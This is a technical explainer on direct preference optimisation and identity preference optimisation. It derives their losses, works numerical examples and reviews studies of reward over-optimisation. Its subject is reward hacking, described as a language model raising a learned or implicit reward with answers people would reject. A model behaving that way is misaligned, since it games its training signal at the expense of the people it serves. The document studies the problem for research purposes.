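# Reward hacking under direct preference optimisation, and whether IPO reduces it

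## How preference pairs train a model, and what reward hacking means here

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Someone reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes that answer more likely relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a second model to score answers and then train the language model to get high scores.

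Taken far enough, RLHF training favours answers that the scoring model rates highly but people do not, which researchers call reward hacking. DPO has no separate scoring model, but models trained with it also get worse past a certain point, and several later methods try to prevent that. One of the best known is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives every comparison a fixed target. Judging whether such a method helps requires knowing what DPO optimises and what could count as hacking it.

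### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, the answer y_w that a person preferred, and the answer y_l that they rejected. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on the answers of 21 language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions can change and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. This one label doesn't show which of these differences led to the choice.

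Turning labels into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It posits a hidden reward r(x, y) for every answer and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. If two answers have rewards 2 and 1, the chance of preferring the first is σ(1), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Rewards of 102 and 101 give 0.73 again. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward doesn't change any prediction, so preference pairs can only reveal differences in reward. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

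The simple form of the model also assumes that one set of rewards fits all annotators. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated rewards before any optimisation begins.

### The reference policy and KL divergence

For a given prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Seen this way the model is a policy, written π(y | x). Training usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good answers, and they keep a frozen copy of it. The frozen copy is the reference policy, π_ref. The standard measure of how far training has moved the policy away from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

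KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 under the reference. Training shifts these to 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The three terms of the sum are then about 0.517, −0.010 and −0.184, and the KL divergence is about 0.32. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) Each term is weighted by the policy's probability, so an answer that has become likely under the policy counts for much more than one that has become unlikely. Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so researchers estimate the sum from samples.

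### The older pipeline

RLHF runs in three stages. The first fine-tunes a language model on demonstrations to produce the reference policy. The second fits a reward model, typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference pairs, which is equivalent to fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood.

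In the third stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β is the regularisation strength, so a large β heavily penalises the policy for moving away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy to the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The pipeline is complex because developers have to train several models and keep sampling from the policy while it learns.

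### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

DPO starts from that same penalised objective and asks which policy would maximise it. For one prompt and a fixed reward, some algebra turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r), where π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, makes the probabilities in π_r add up to one. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never above zero, and reaches zero only when π equals π_r. So the best policy is π_r, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r(x, y) / β) and divides the result by Z(x).

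In the three-answer example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, this formula gives a Z of about 2.79 and the best policy shown above. Answer B has a positive reward but loses a little probability because A gains so much. Lowering β to 0.5 raises A's probability to 0.80 and the KL divergence from 0.32 to 0.92.

For a real model nobody can compute Z, which is why the older pipeline needs reinforcement learning. The idea behind DPO is to use the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its best policy:

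r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward constant is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a probability for each human choice that contains the policy, the reference and nothing else:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π_r(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_r(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

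The last step puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π_r and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood. That yields the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −average of log σ(β h) over the pairs

h = log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The quantity h, called the margin, is how much more the policy favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference does. Before training, the policy and reference are identical, so every margin is zero. Training increases the margins, giving more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Because the margin depends only on the difference between the two answers, it can grow while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one loses the larger share of its probability.

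The expression β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] is the implicit reward. It is the score that DPO in effect learns, and anyone can read it off the policy and the reference without a third model. For the example, with β = 1:

| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Policy probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |

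Every implicit reward is the original reward minus 1.03, which is log Z. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves the differences unchanged, so the margin between A and B is still 1 and the predicted preference is still 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues prove that an implicit reward of this form can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

β has changed its job along the way, though. In the older objective it multiplies a penalty that training computes on the policy's own answers. The DPO loss contains no such term. It uses the policy's probabilities for the two answers in each pair and never samples from the policy. The match with the penalised objective is a statement about exact optima, under a Bradley–Terry model that holds and with data that reach every answer. A finite set of pairs promises much less.

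### Early results and the win rate

In the first experiments, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts had a win rate of about 61% against summaries written by people, compared with 57% for PPO. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's answer to a baseline answer. Here the judge was a language model, GPT-4, used in place of human raters.

GPT-4 was an imperfect stand-in for human judges. When Rafailov and colleagues asked people to choose between DPO and PPO summaries, they preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 47% of the time under a simple instruction and 54% under one that also asked which summary was more concise, so the wording of the instruction changed which method came out ahead. With the simple instruction, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. On single verdicts, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as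 people agreed with each other, so the win rate is a usable measure of quality, but differences of a few points may not be reliable.

These models had up to six billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. In the dialogue results, the win rate fell slightly late in training. The researchers asked whether this was reward over-optimisation in a new form, but left the question open.

### Over-optimisation with a reward model

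Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured over-optimisation in the older pipeline. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold model scored the policy's outputs.

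The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple curve fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

R is the gain in gold score since the start of training. α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the regularisation strength in DPO. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score rises until d is about 2.7, a KL divergence of roughly 7.4. It returns to its starting value at a KL divergence of about 55, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training. The curve is an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold very close to the origin, where its slope is infinite.

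Part of any proxy's score is noise, and some of the optimisation selects for that noise. They link this effect to α, and it makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy predicts. Ordinary noise cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and they link it to β. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more data also helped. A larger policy made little difference, as policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

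Later work gives this explanation some direct support. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the answers that a policy produced during RLHF by whether they contained words or word fragments with practically no support in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model about 76% of the time on pairs of supported answers, but 58% of the time on unsupported ones, which is not far above chance. The share of unsupported answers grew as training went on.

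Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only stopped the run earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training by hand would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to settings. Still, the same question applies to every objective meant to hold the policy back, including IPO. It may improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, or it may only keep the policy from moving as far along the same curve.

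They also found that reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much optimisation two different algorithms have applied. Comparisons between training losses at equal KL therefore call for caution.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge a large limitation of this set-up. Because the gold model is the truth by definition, the experiment can't be used to measure the gap between labels and what people want, which arises, for example, when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right.

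### What "reward hacking" can mean without a reward model

Reward hacking has a clear meaning in the older pipeline. Liu and colleagues distinguish the learned reward from an answer's true but unobserved utility, and say that reward hacking occurs when optimisation drives the policy towards answers with high learned reward but without correspondingly high utility. A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail this way, because optimisation favours answers whose utility the model overestimates. Dai and colleagues likewise describe over-optimisation as a policy exploiting imperfections in the reward model, and treat reward hacking as another name for it.

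A strict definition of reward hacking excludes DPO, which has no separate reward model whose flaws a policy could exploit. DPO's problem would more naturally be called overfitting, because the policy fits a finite set of pairs too closely and generalises badly.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for DPO and its relatives, but they report the same hump, in which the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows. Gao's curve fits their data with the win rate in place of the gold score, but a plain quadratic in d fits about as well, so the good fit is weak evidence about the mechanism. Some runs performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data, so the simplest overfitting explanation, repeated exposure to the same pairs,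 cannot account for the start of their decline.

The term "reward hacking" is hard to apply to DPO. In the older pipeline, one can plot the reward model's score against the gold score and see them diverge. DPO's implicit reward cannot reveal hacking in this way, because a high value means only that training has made an answer more likely. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the implicit reward is β times the average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). In the three-answer example, the average implicit reward and β · KL are both 0.32. This average rises whenever the policy moves away from the reference, whether its answers get better or worse.

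The evidence therefore has to come from outside the policy, from people or from a judge that stands in for them. Accepting this resolves much of the disagreement over terminology. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In overfitting, the measure is the score on a finite sample. In DPO, that sample is the set of preference pairs, and training minimises the loss on them.

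Definitions of over-optimisation also differ in whether quality has to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term only when a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues also include cases where quality levels off. Their wider definition is more useful for DPO, because a win rate that stays flat as the model moves further from the reference model is already a warning.

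From here on, over-optimisation means that further training improves the trained objective while true quality stalls or falls. Reward hacking means that the policy scores well on a learned or implicit reward by giving answers that people would not prefer. In DPO, these are answers that training has made more likely but that people would reject. A run whose loss keeps improving while its win rate drops has over-optimised, whatever the cause. Calling it reward hacking also requires finding the answers that gained probability and showing that people would reject them.

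## Why the DPO loss keeps widening the gap between two answers

On a single preference pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where h is the margin. This loss always falls as h rises, so no finite margin minimises it. Training on that pair alone would keep raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one for as long as it ran.

How strongly it does so depends on the slope of the loss:

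dL/dh = −β σ(−βh)

The size of this slope, βσ(−βh), is the pair's weight in each update. At β = 0.1 it shrinks quickly but never reaches zero:

| Margin h | Logistic factor σ(−βh) | Weight βσ(−βh) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.0007 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |

At h = 50, the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one are about 5 × 10²¹ times what they were under the reference. A ratio this large can come from small changes at each token, because log-probabilities add up over an answer. Over 200 tokens, a margin of 50 averages 0.25 per token.

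The growth also slows down. If one pair trains alone and a given change in the model's weights always has the same effect on the margin h, then h eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. At β = 0.1, every tenfold increase in steps adds about 23 to h.

### The log-odds in the objective

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, traced this behaviour to the way DPO turns preferences into rewards. They write p\*(y ≻ y′) for the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′, and study policies that maximise

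average of Ψ(p\*(y ≻ y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, and y′ from whatever distribution supplied the answers for comparison. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. It converts a preference probability into a reward, and τ is the regularisation strength, in the role that β has in DPO. They call this general objective ΨPO. Its best policy has the same form as the one behind DPO, with an average of Ψ where the reward used to be:

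π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(average over y′ of Ψ(p\*(y ≻ y′)) / τ)

DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds, which is the inverse of σ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it therefore returns the reward difference r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy.

The log-odds rise without limit as the probability approaches 1. They are 0 at a probability of 0.5, 1.39 at 0.8 and 4.60 at 0.99, so an increase from 0.99 to about 0.9975 earns as much reward as one from 0.5 to 0.8. Azar and colleagues consider this undesirable, since the increase from 0.99 makes almost no difference to how often people get the answer they prefer.

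With only two possible answers, the best policy's margin is the log-odds divided by the regularisation strength:

| Share of people who prefer the first answer | Best margin at β = 0.1 | Best margin at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.39 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.6 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Raising the regularisation strength β shrinks the margin between two answers only if that margin is finite. If one answer is always preferred, the margin is infinite, and the best policy gives the other answer zero probability at any β. A bounded Ψ would prevent this, which is why IPO uses the identity, Ψ(q) = q.

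### Small samples look unanimous

The DPO loss can favour an infinitely wide gap even though people rarely agree completely about two plausible answers, because training uses recorded labels, and a few labels can easily agree by chance. If 80% of people prefer an answer, it wins three out of three independent comparisons with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. If the pair has only one label, one answer always wins every recorded comparison, and in this example there is a one in five chance that it is the answer most people like less.

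Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or at most a few, while the policy may have billions of parameters. They analyse a simplified setting in which no answer appears in more than one pair and every answer has its own adjustable parameter. In this setting, every policy that minimises the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every training pair. This holds for any β above zero, although in their account β can slow the approach to that solution.

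Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three possible answers and a policy that had one parameter for each. Every pair appeared once in the data, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on a, at every regularisation strength they tried. They also describe the opposite case, where DPO pushes the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. They expect this case to be much more common in real data, because many answers appear only once in a small dataset drawn from a huge space of answers.

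Conflicting labels bring back a finite optimum. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the older pipeline have the same best policy whenever some set of finite rewards fits the labels best, even if people's preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pairs with one label each and no answers in common don't meet that condition.

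These results concern how far the policy moves, not whether its answers get worse. If people do prefer a to b, a policy that never gives b may be good. But the loss treats one person's choice as certain, and the regularisation meant to offset weak evidence has no effect on the optimum. Whether people would object to the resulting answers depends on what else changes as the gap grows.

### How a reward model can protect the policy

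On unanimous labels, the best-fitting reward difference for an explicit reward model is also infinite. Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models underfit, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty in the next stage can balance them. A reward difference of 2, for example, gives a margin of 20 at β = 0.1 and 2 at β = 1, so β works as intended. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this regularisation.

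Fisch and colleagues point out that any reward model that outputs finite numbers implies preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so training a policy to match its scores does not push any answer's probability to zero.

This explanation is plausible, but the protection comes from how developers train reward models. A large reward model trained for long enough on the same labels would also keep increasing its score differences. Developers avoid this by regularising the model or stopping its training early, and they can stop DPO early too. Underfitting also does not always prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues used explicit reward models in their gold-model experiments, and the gold score still fell.

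### How far practical runs get

Everything above describes the minimum of the loss, but language-model training normally ends long before reaching it. Developers often run DPO for only one or a few passes through the data. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, therefore study runs in which the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. They give conditions under which the policy already ranks every training pair correctly and most new pairs as well. Under those conditions, learning which answer people prefer doesn't require an enormous margin.

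Shared parameters are another difference between a real model and the toy examples. Updating a language model on one pair changes its probabilities for other answers too. Im and Li work this out for answers one word fragment long, with training restricted to the model's final layer. The rate at which pair j's margin grows is then proportional to a sum over all training pairs i:

Σ_i σ(−βh_i) · (overlap between the answers of i and j) · (similarity of their prompts)

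When two pairs have similar prompts and the same preferred answer, training on one raises the other's margin, but if their labels conflict, training on one lowers the other's margin. Five very similar pairs, four labelled one way and one the opposite way, therefore act somewhat like a single pair with five labels, and the margin that minimises the loss becomes finite.

How often this happens depends on whether the model can tell the pairs apart. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes that a model with a limited number of parameters can represent only some of the possible reward functions, so it may be unable to reach the optimum for an unrestricted policy. But a model with billions of parameters can probably separate most of the pairs in an ordinary preference dataset. Sharing parameters also has the opposite effect, because pairs that agree widen each other's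 gaps, including gaps between answers that nobody labelled.

The stopping point brings back a role for β, though an odd one. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the pair's weight falls below some tolerance ε. This stands for the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βh) equal to ε gives the final margin:

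h = (1/β) · log(β/ε − 1), for β above 2ε

When β is 2ε or less, the weight starts at or below the tolerance, and the policy hardly moves. As β rises above 2ε, the final margin grows to a peak near β = 4.6ε and then shrinks. With ε = 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov fitted, the formula gives a margin of zero at β = 0.001, about 460 at the peak, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. The fit supports the shape of this curve better than the exact numbers.

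Kruzhilov's measurements on a four-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. As β fell from 0.01 to 0.002, the KL divergence per token rose from 0.54 to 0.83, but at the smallest β tested, the policy stayed close to the reference. These runs used plain gradient descent. The optimisers that developers normally use rescale each update and partly hide the effect, although it reappeared with one of them at very small β. All the models were small, and Kruzhilov trained only a small set of added weights in each.

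The claim that β makes no difference holds only at the optimum. In practical runs, a larger β does keep the policy closer to the reference beyond the peak, because the weight on each pair fades at a smaller margin. The result also depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports measurements on held-out pairs in which the weight fades substantially for some combinations of model and dataset and only slightly for others, so the pressure to widen the gap that remains at the end of a run has to be measured in each case.

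### What early stopping can rescue

Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can curb this kind of overfitting, and theory supports this. The DPO loss has the same form as the loss in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied the case where the model has at least as many parameters as training examples and the labels contain noise. If gradient descent runs indefinitely, the weights grow without limit and the predicted probabilities stay wrong however much data there is, whereas stopping at the right time gives probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Early stopping also gives a solution similar to that from an explicit penalty on large weights.

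Language models are not linear, so none of this is proven for training them with DPO. Even in the linear case, the right stopping time depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice. The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, trained models of seven and eight billion parameters with DPO. The win rate against the starting model rose over the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then dropped sharply. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the best win rate. Other runs peak within the first epoch, so stopping after a fixed number of epochs isn't safe either.

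One reason is that the loss depends on the margin h only through the product βh. A margin of 200 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 100 at β = 0.02 give the same loss. Kruzhilov found two runs with nearly identical held-out losses whose KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and whose win rates differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about 10. The loss doesn't measure how far a policy has moved, and it is especially misleading for choosing between values of β.

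*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) suggests monitoring the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, and stopping training when entropy falls below a threshold. This measures a property of the policy's own output, but the threshold would have to vary by task because some prompts, such as a request for a random number, need a wide spread.

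Even a well-chosen stopping time applies to every pair in the dataset. Fisch and colleagues studied DPO in a very simple model that ignores word order, and found that training lowers the probability of a preferred answer faster when the rejected answer is similar to it. Stopping early enough to limit this drop leaves the policy undertrained on pairs whose answers clearly differ.

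## How IPO sets a target for the gap

Unlike early stopping, which leaves the DPO loss unchanged, IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed, changes the loss. Under IPO, even a pair on which everyone agrees has a finite best margin, and the regularisation strength τ determines its size.

### A reward between 0 and 1

IPO starts from the ΨPO objective described above and sets Ψ(q) = q, the identity function. An answer's reward is then the average chance that a person prefers it to an answer from the comparison distribution, μ:

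s(y) = average of p\*(y ≻ y′) over answers y′ from μ

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as ordinary KL-penalised RLHF with this average as the reward, when the comparison answers come from the reference policy. The reward doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model and is defined even if people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

The best policy has the familiar form:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(s(y) / τ)

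Dividing this formula for one answer by the same formula for another removes the normalising constant. Taking logarithms then gives the best margin between them:

h\*(y, y′) = (s(y) − s(y′)) / τ

Since s(y) lies between 0 and 1, no margin can exceed 1/τ. With only two possible answers, s(y) − s(y′) works out to p − ½, where p is the share of people who prefer the first. The best margins are then very different from DPO's:

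| Share who prefer the first answer | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 | 0.50 |

Going from 99% agreement to complete agreement barely increases IPO's margin. If the reference policy gives both answers a probability of 0.5 and everyone prefers the first, IPO's best policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

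### From equations to a squared error

For a real prompt nobody knows s(y), and estimating it would mean asking people to compare each answer with many others. Azar and colleagues get round this by treating the margin formula as a set of equations, one for each pair of answers, and looking for a policy that satisfies them all. The average squared error measures how far a policy is from doing so:

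average of [h(y, y′) − (s(y) − s(y′)) / τ]², with y and y′ both from μ

At the best policy this error is zero. The IPO paper proves that no other policy minimises it, provided that μ and the reference give positive probability to exactly the same answers. Real preference data don't meet this condition. The proof also treats each answer's log-probability as freely adjustable, which makes the loss a quadratic with no local minima besides the global one. In a language model, the log-probabilities depend on shared parameters, so the loss may have other local minima.

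The next step replaces the unknown scores with recorded labels. Let I(y, y′) be 1 if the person asked prefers y to y′ and 0 otherwise. The new loss is

average of [h(y, y′) − I(y, y′) / τ]²

The replacement works only on average over all the pairs, so the target looks wrong for any single pair. For example, if people are evenly split between two answers that do equally well against all the others, the answers' scores differ by 0, but the average label is ½.

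If u(y) stands for log[π(y) / π_ref(y)], then h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). Expanding either squared error gives h², minus twice the product of h and its target, plus the target squared. The h² term is the same in both losses, and the squared target does not depend on the policy. So the two losses differ only by a constant if the product of h and its target has the same average in both.

In the loss with labels, fix y and average over y′. The average label is s(y). Now fix y′ and average over y. The average label is the chance that a random answer beats y′, which is 1 − s(y′). Putting these together gives

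average of h · I = average of u(y) · s(y) − average of u(y′) · (1 − s(y′)) = average of (2s(y) − 1) · u(y)

In the loss with true scores, the product is (u(y) − u(y′)) · (s(y) − s(y′)). It has the same average as the product with labels, because y and y′ are independent and the average of s is ½. That average is ½ because two answers drawn from the same distribution are equally likely to win. One yes-or-no label per pair therefore gives the right loss on average, although a small sample of labels can still be unrepresentative.

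This argument depends on both answers being independent draws from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model doesn't meet this condition, so minimising the loss on it may not give the policy that IPO is meant to find.

Finally, each recorded comparison can enter the loss in both orders. With the preferred answer first, the label is 1 and the target is 1/τ. With the rejected answer first, the label is 0, the target is zero and the margin changes sign. Averaging the two gives

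½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

Here h is again the margin of the preferred answer over the rejected one. Dropping the constant leaves the IPO loss:

L_IPO = average of (h − 1/(2τ))² over the pairs

The target 1/(2τ) is halfway between 1/τ and zero. Using both orders also reduces the random variation in the loss.

The slope of this loss, 2(h − 1/(2τ)), changes sign at the target, so training narrows any gap wider than the target. With β = τ = 0.1, IPO's target is 5. At a gap of 10, DPO's gradient still widens the gap and is about half its initial size, while IPO's gradient narrows the gap and is as large as it was at the start of training.

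The squared error also has the drawback that a mislabelled pair can have more influence under IPO than under DPO. If the policy strongly favours the rejected answer, IPO's pull on the pair keeps growing as the margin becomes more negative, whereas DPO's pull never exceeds β. At a margin of −20, IPO's pull is five times its initial value and DPO's is 1.8 times.

### Three answers in order

The three-answer dataset from the previous section, with a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c, shows how the targets interact. With a uniform reference, IPO's target is 1/(2τ) for each of the three margins. They cannot all hold, because the margin between a and c is the sum of the other two. If x is the margin between neighbouring answers, the loss is

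2(x − 1/(2τ))² + (2x − 1/(2τ))²

This is smallest at x = 1/(3τ), where the margin between a and c is 2/(3τ). That is above the target of 1/(2τ), so the target is not a cap on the margin.

The formula for the best policy gives the same result. If μ is uniform and each answer ties with itself, the scores of a, b and c are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so neighbours differ by 1/3. The resulting probabilities are:

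| Method | a | b | c | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| IPO, τ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.10 |
| DPO in the limit, any β | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |

When Azar and colleagues trained with IPO on this dataset, a large τ kept the policy from putting all its probability on a, which DPO had done. But with a small τ, IPO is almost as extreme. At τ = 0.01, its best policy gives b a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, effectively zero.

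The margins also depend on which answers people happened to compare. Suppose c makes up 80% of the comparison answers, and a and b make up 10% each. Both a and b now win most of their comparisons, so their scores are closer, at 0.95 and 0.85. The best margin between them falls from 0.33/τ to 0.1/τ, even though people still always prefer a to b. DPO's optimum wouldn't change in this way if the Bradley–Terry model held exactly and the data covered every answer. IPO's optimum changes because its reward measures how often an answer beats a particular set of other answers. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes this dependence explicit by defining IPO against a fixed policy μ, and also studies an online version that trains on the policy's own answers.

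### Preferences that go in a circle

Azar and colleagues also tried DPO and IPO on four answers, using preferences between them that no set of rewards can reproduce. The first answer beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. They report that at τ = 0.1, IPO chose the fourth answer and DPO chose the first. They attribute DPO's choice to the first answer's 99% win rate over the second, which becomes a very large reward when converted to log-odds.

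The probabilities they print don't support this explanation, at least if every pair is equally common. The scores of the four answers are 0.50, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.69, and IPO's best policy at τ = 0.1 gives the fourth a probability of 0.78. For DPO, write r(y) for the implicit reward. At the minimum of the loss, every answer satisfies

average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over answers y′ from μ = s(y)

The left side increases with r(y), so the implicit rewards have the same order as the scores. DPO should therefore also choose the fourth answer, giving it more than 99% of the probability at β = 0.1. The reported difference must come from something else, such as uneven sampling of the pairs or unfinished training.

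The equation holds beyond this example. DPO and IPO rank answers by implicit reward in the same order whenever both answers in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the policy is unrestricted, and DPO has a finite optimum. IPO changes how far the policy moves towards the answers that win most often, but not which answers those are. If annotators systematically favour a flaw, the best policy under either loss favours it too.

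### Equal coefficients, unequal pressure

DPO's β and IPO's τ both set the regularisation strength, but on different scales, so the methods are not directly comparable at equal values, even though software often uses one name for both parameters. IPO's target gap h satisfies τh = 1/2. At the same gap, DPO with β = τ has a fitted preference of σ(1/2), or about 62%, and its loss still falls as the gap widens.

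In their over-optimisation experiments, Rafailov and colleagues write the IPO loss as (βh − 1)², which sets the target at h = 1/β. This is twice the target in Azar's version at the same coefficient, so their β corresponds to τ = β/2.

| Coefficient | IPO target, 1/(2τ) | IPO target, 1/β | DPO margin at a fitted preference of 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 460 |

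Rafailov and colleagues report that IPO generally ended with a lower KL divergence than DPO "under the same constraint", meaning the same β. The difference in scale would by itself account for some of this reduction, since IPO stops widening a margin at a point where DPO continues. Showing that IPO is the better loss would require tuning each method's coefficient separately or comparing quality at equal KL divergence.

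In *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*, Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to summarise Reddit posts and scored its summaries with a reward model. DPO scored highest at a coefficient of 0.1 and IPO at 0.01, which gives IPO a target margin of 50. At that margin, DPO with β = 0.1 has fitted a preference probability of 99.3% and has little gradient left to widen the margin, so the two best settings are similar in strength despite the tenfold difference. The coefficients tested were about a factor of three apart, and the result covers only one model and one task.

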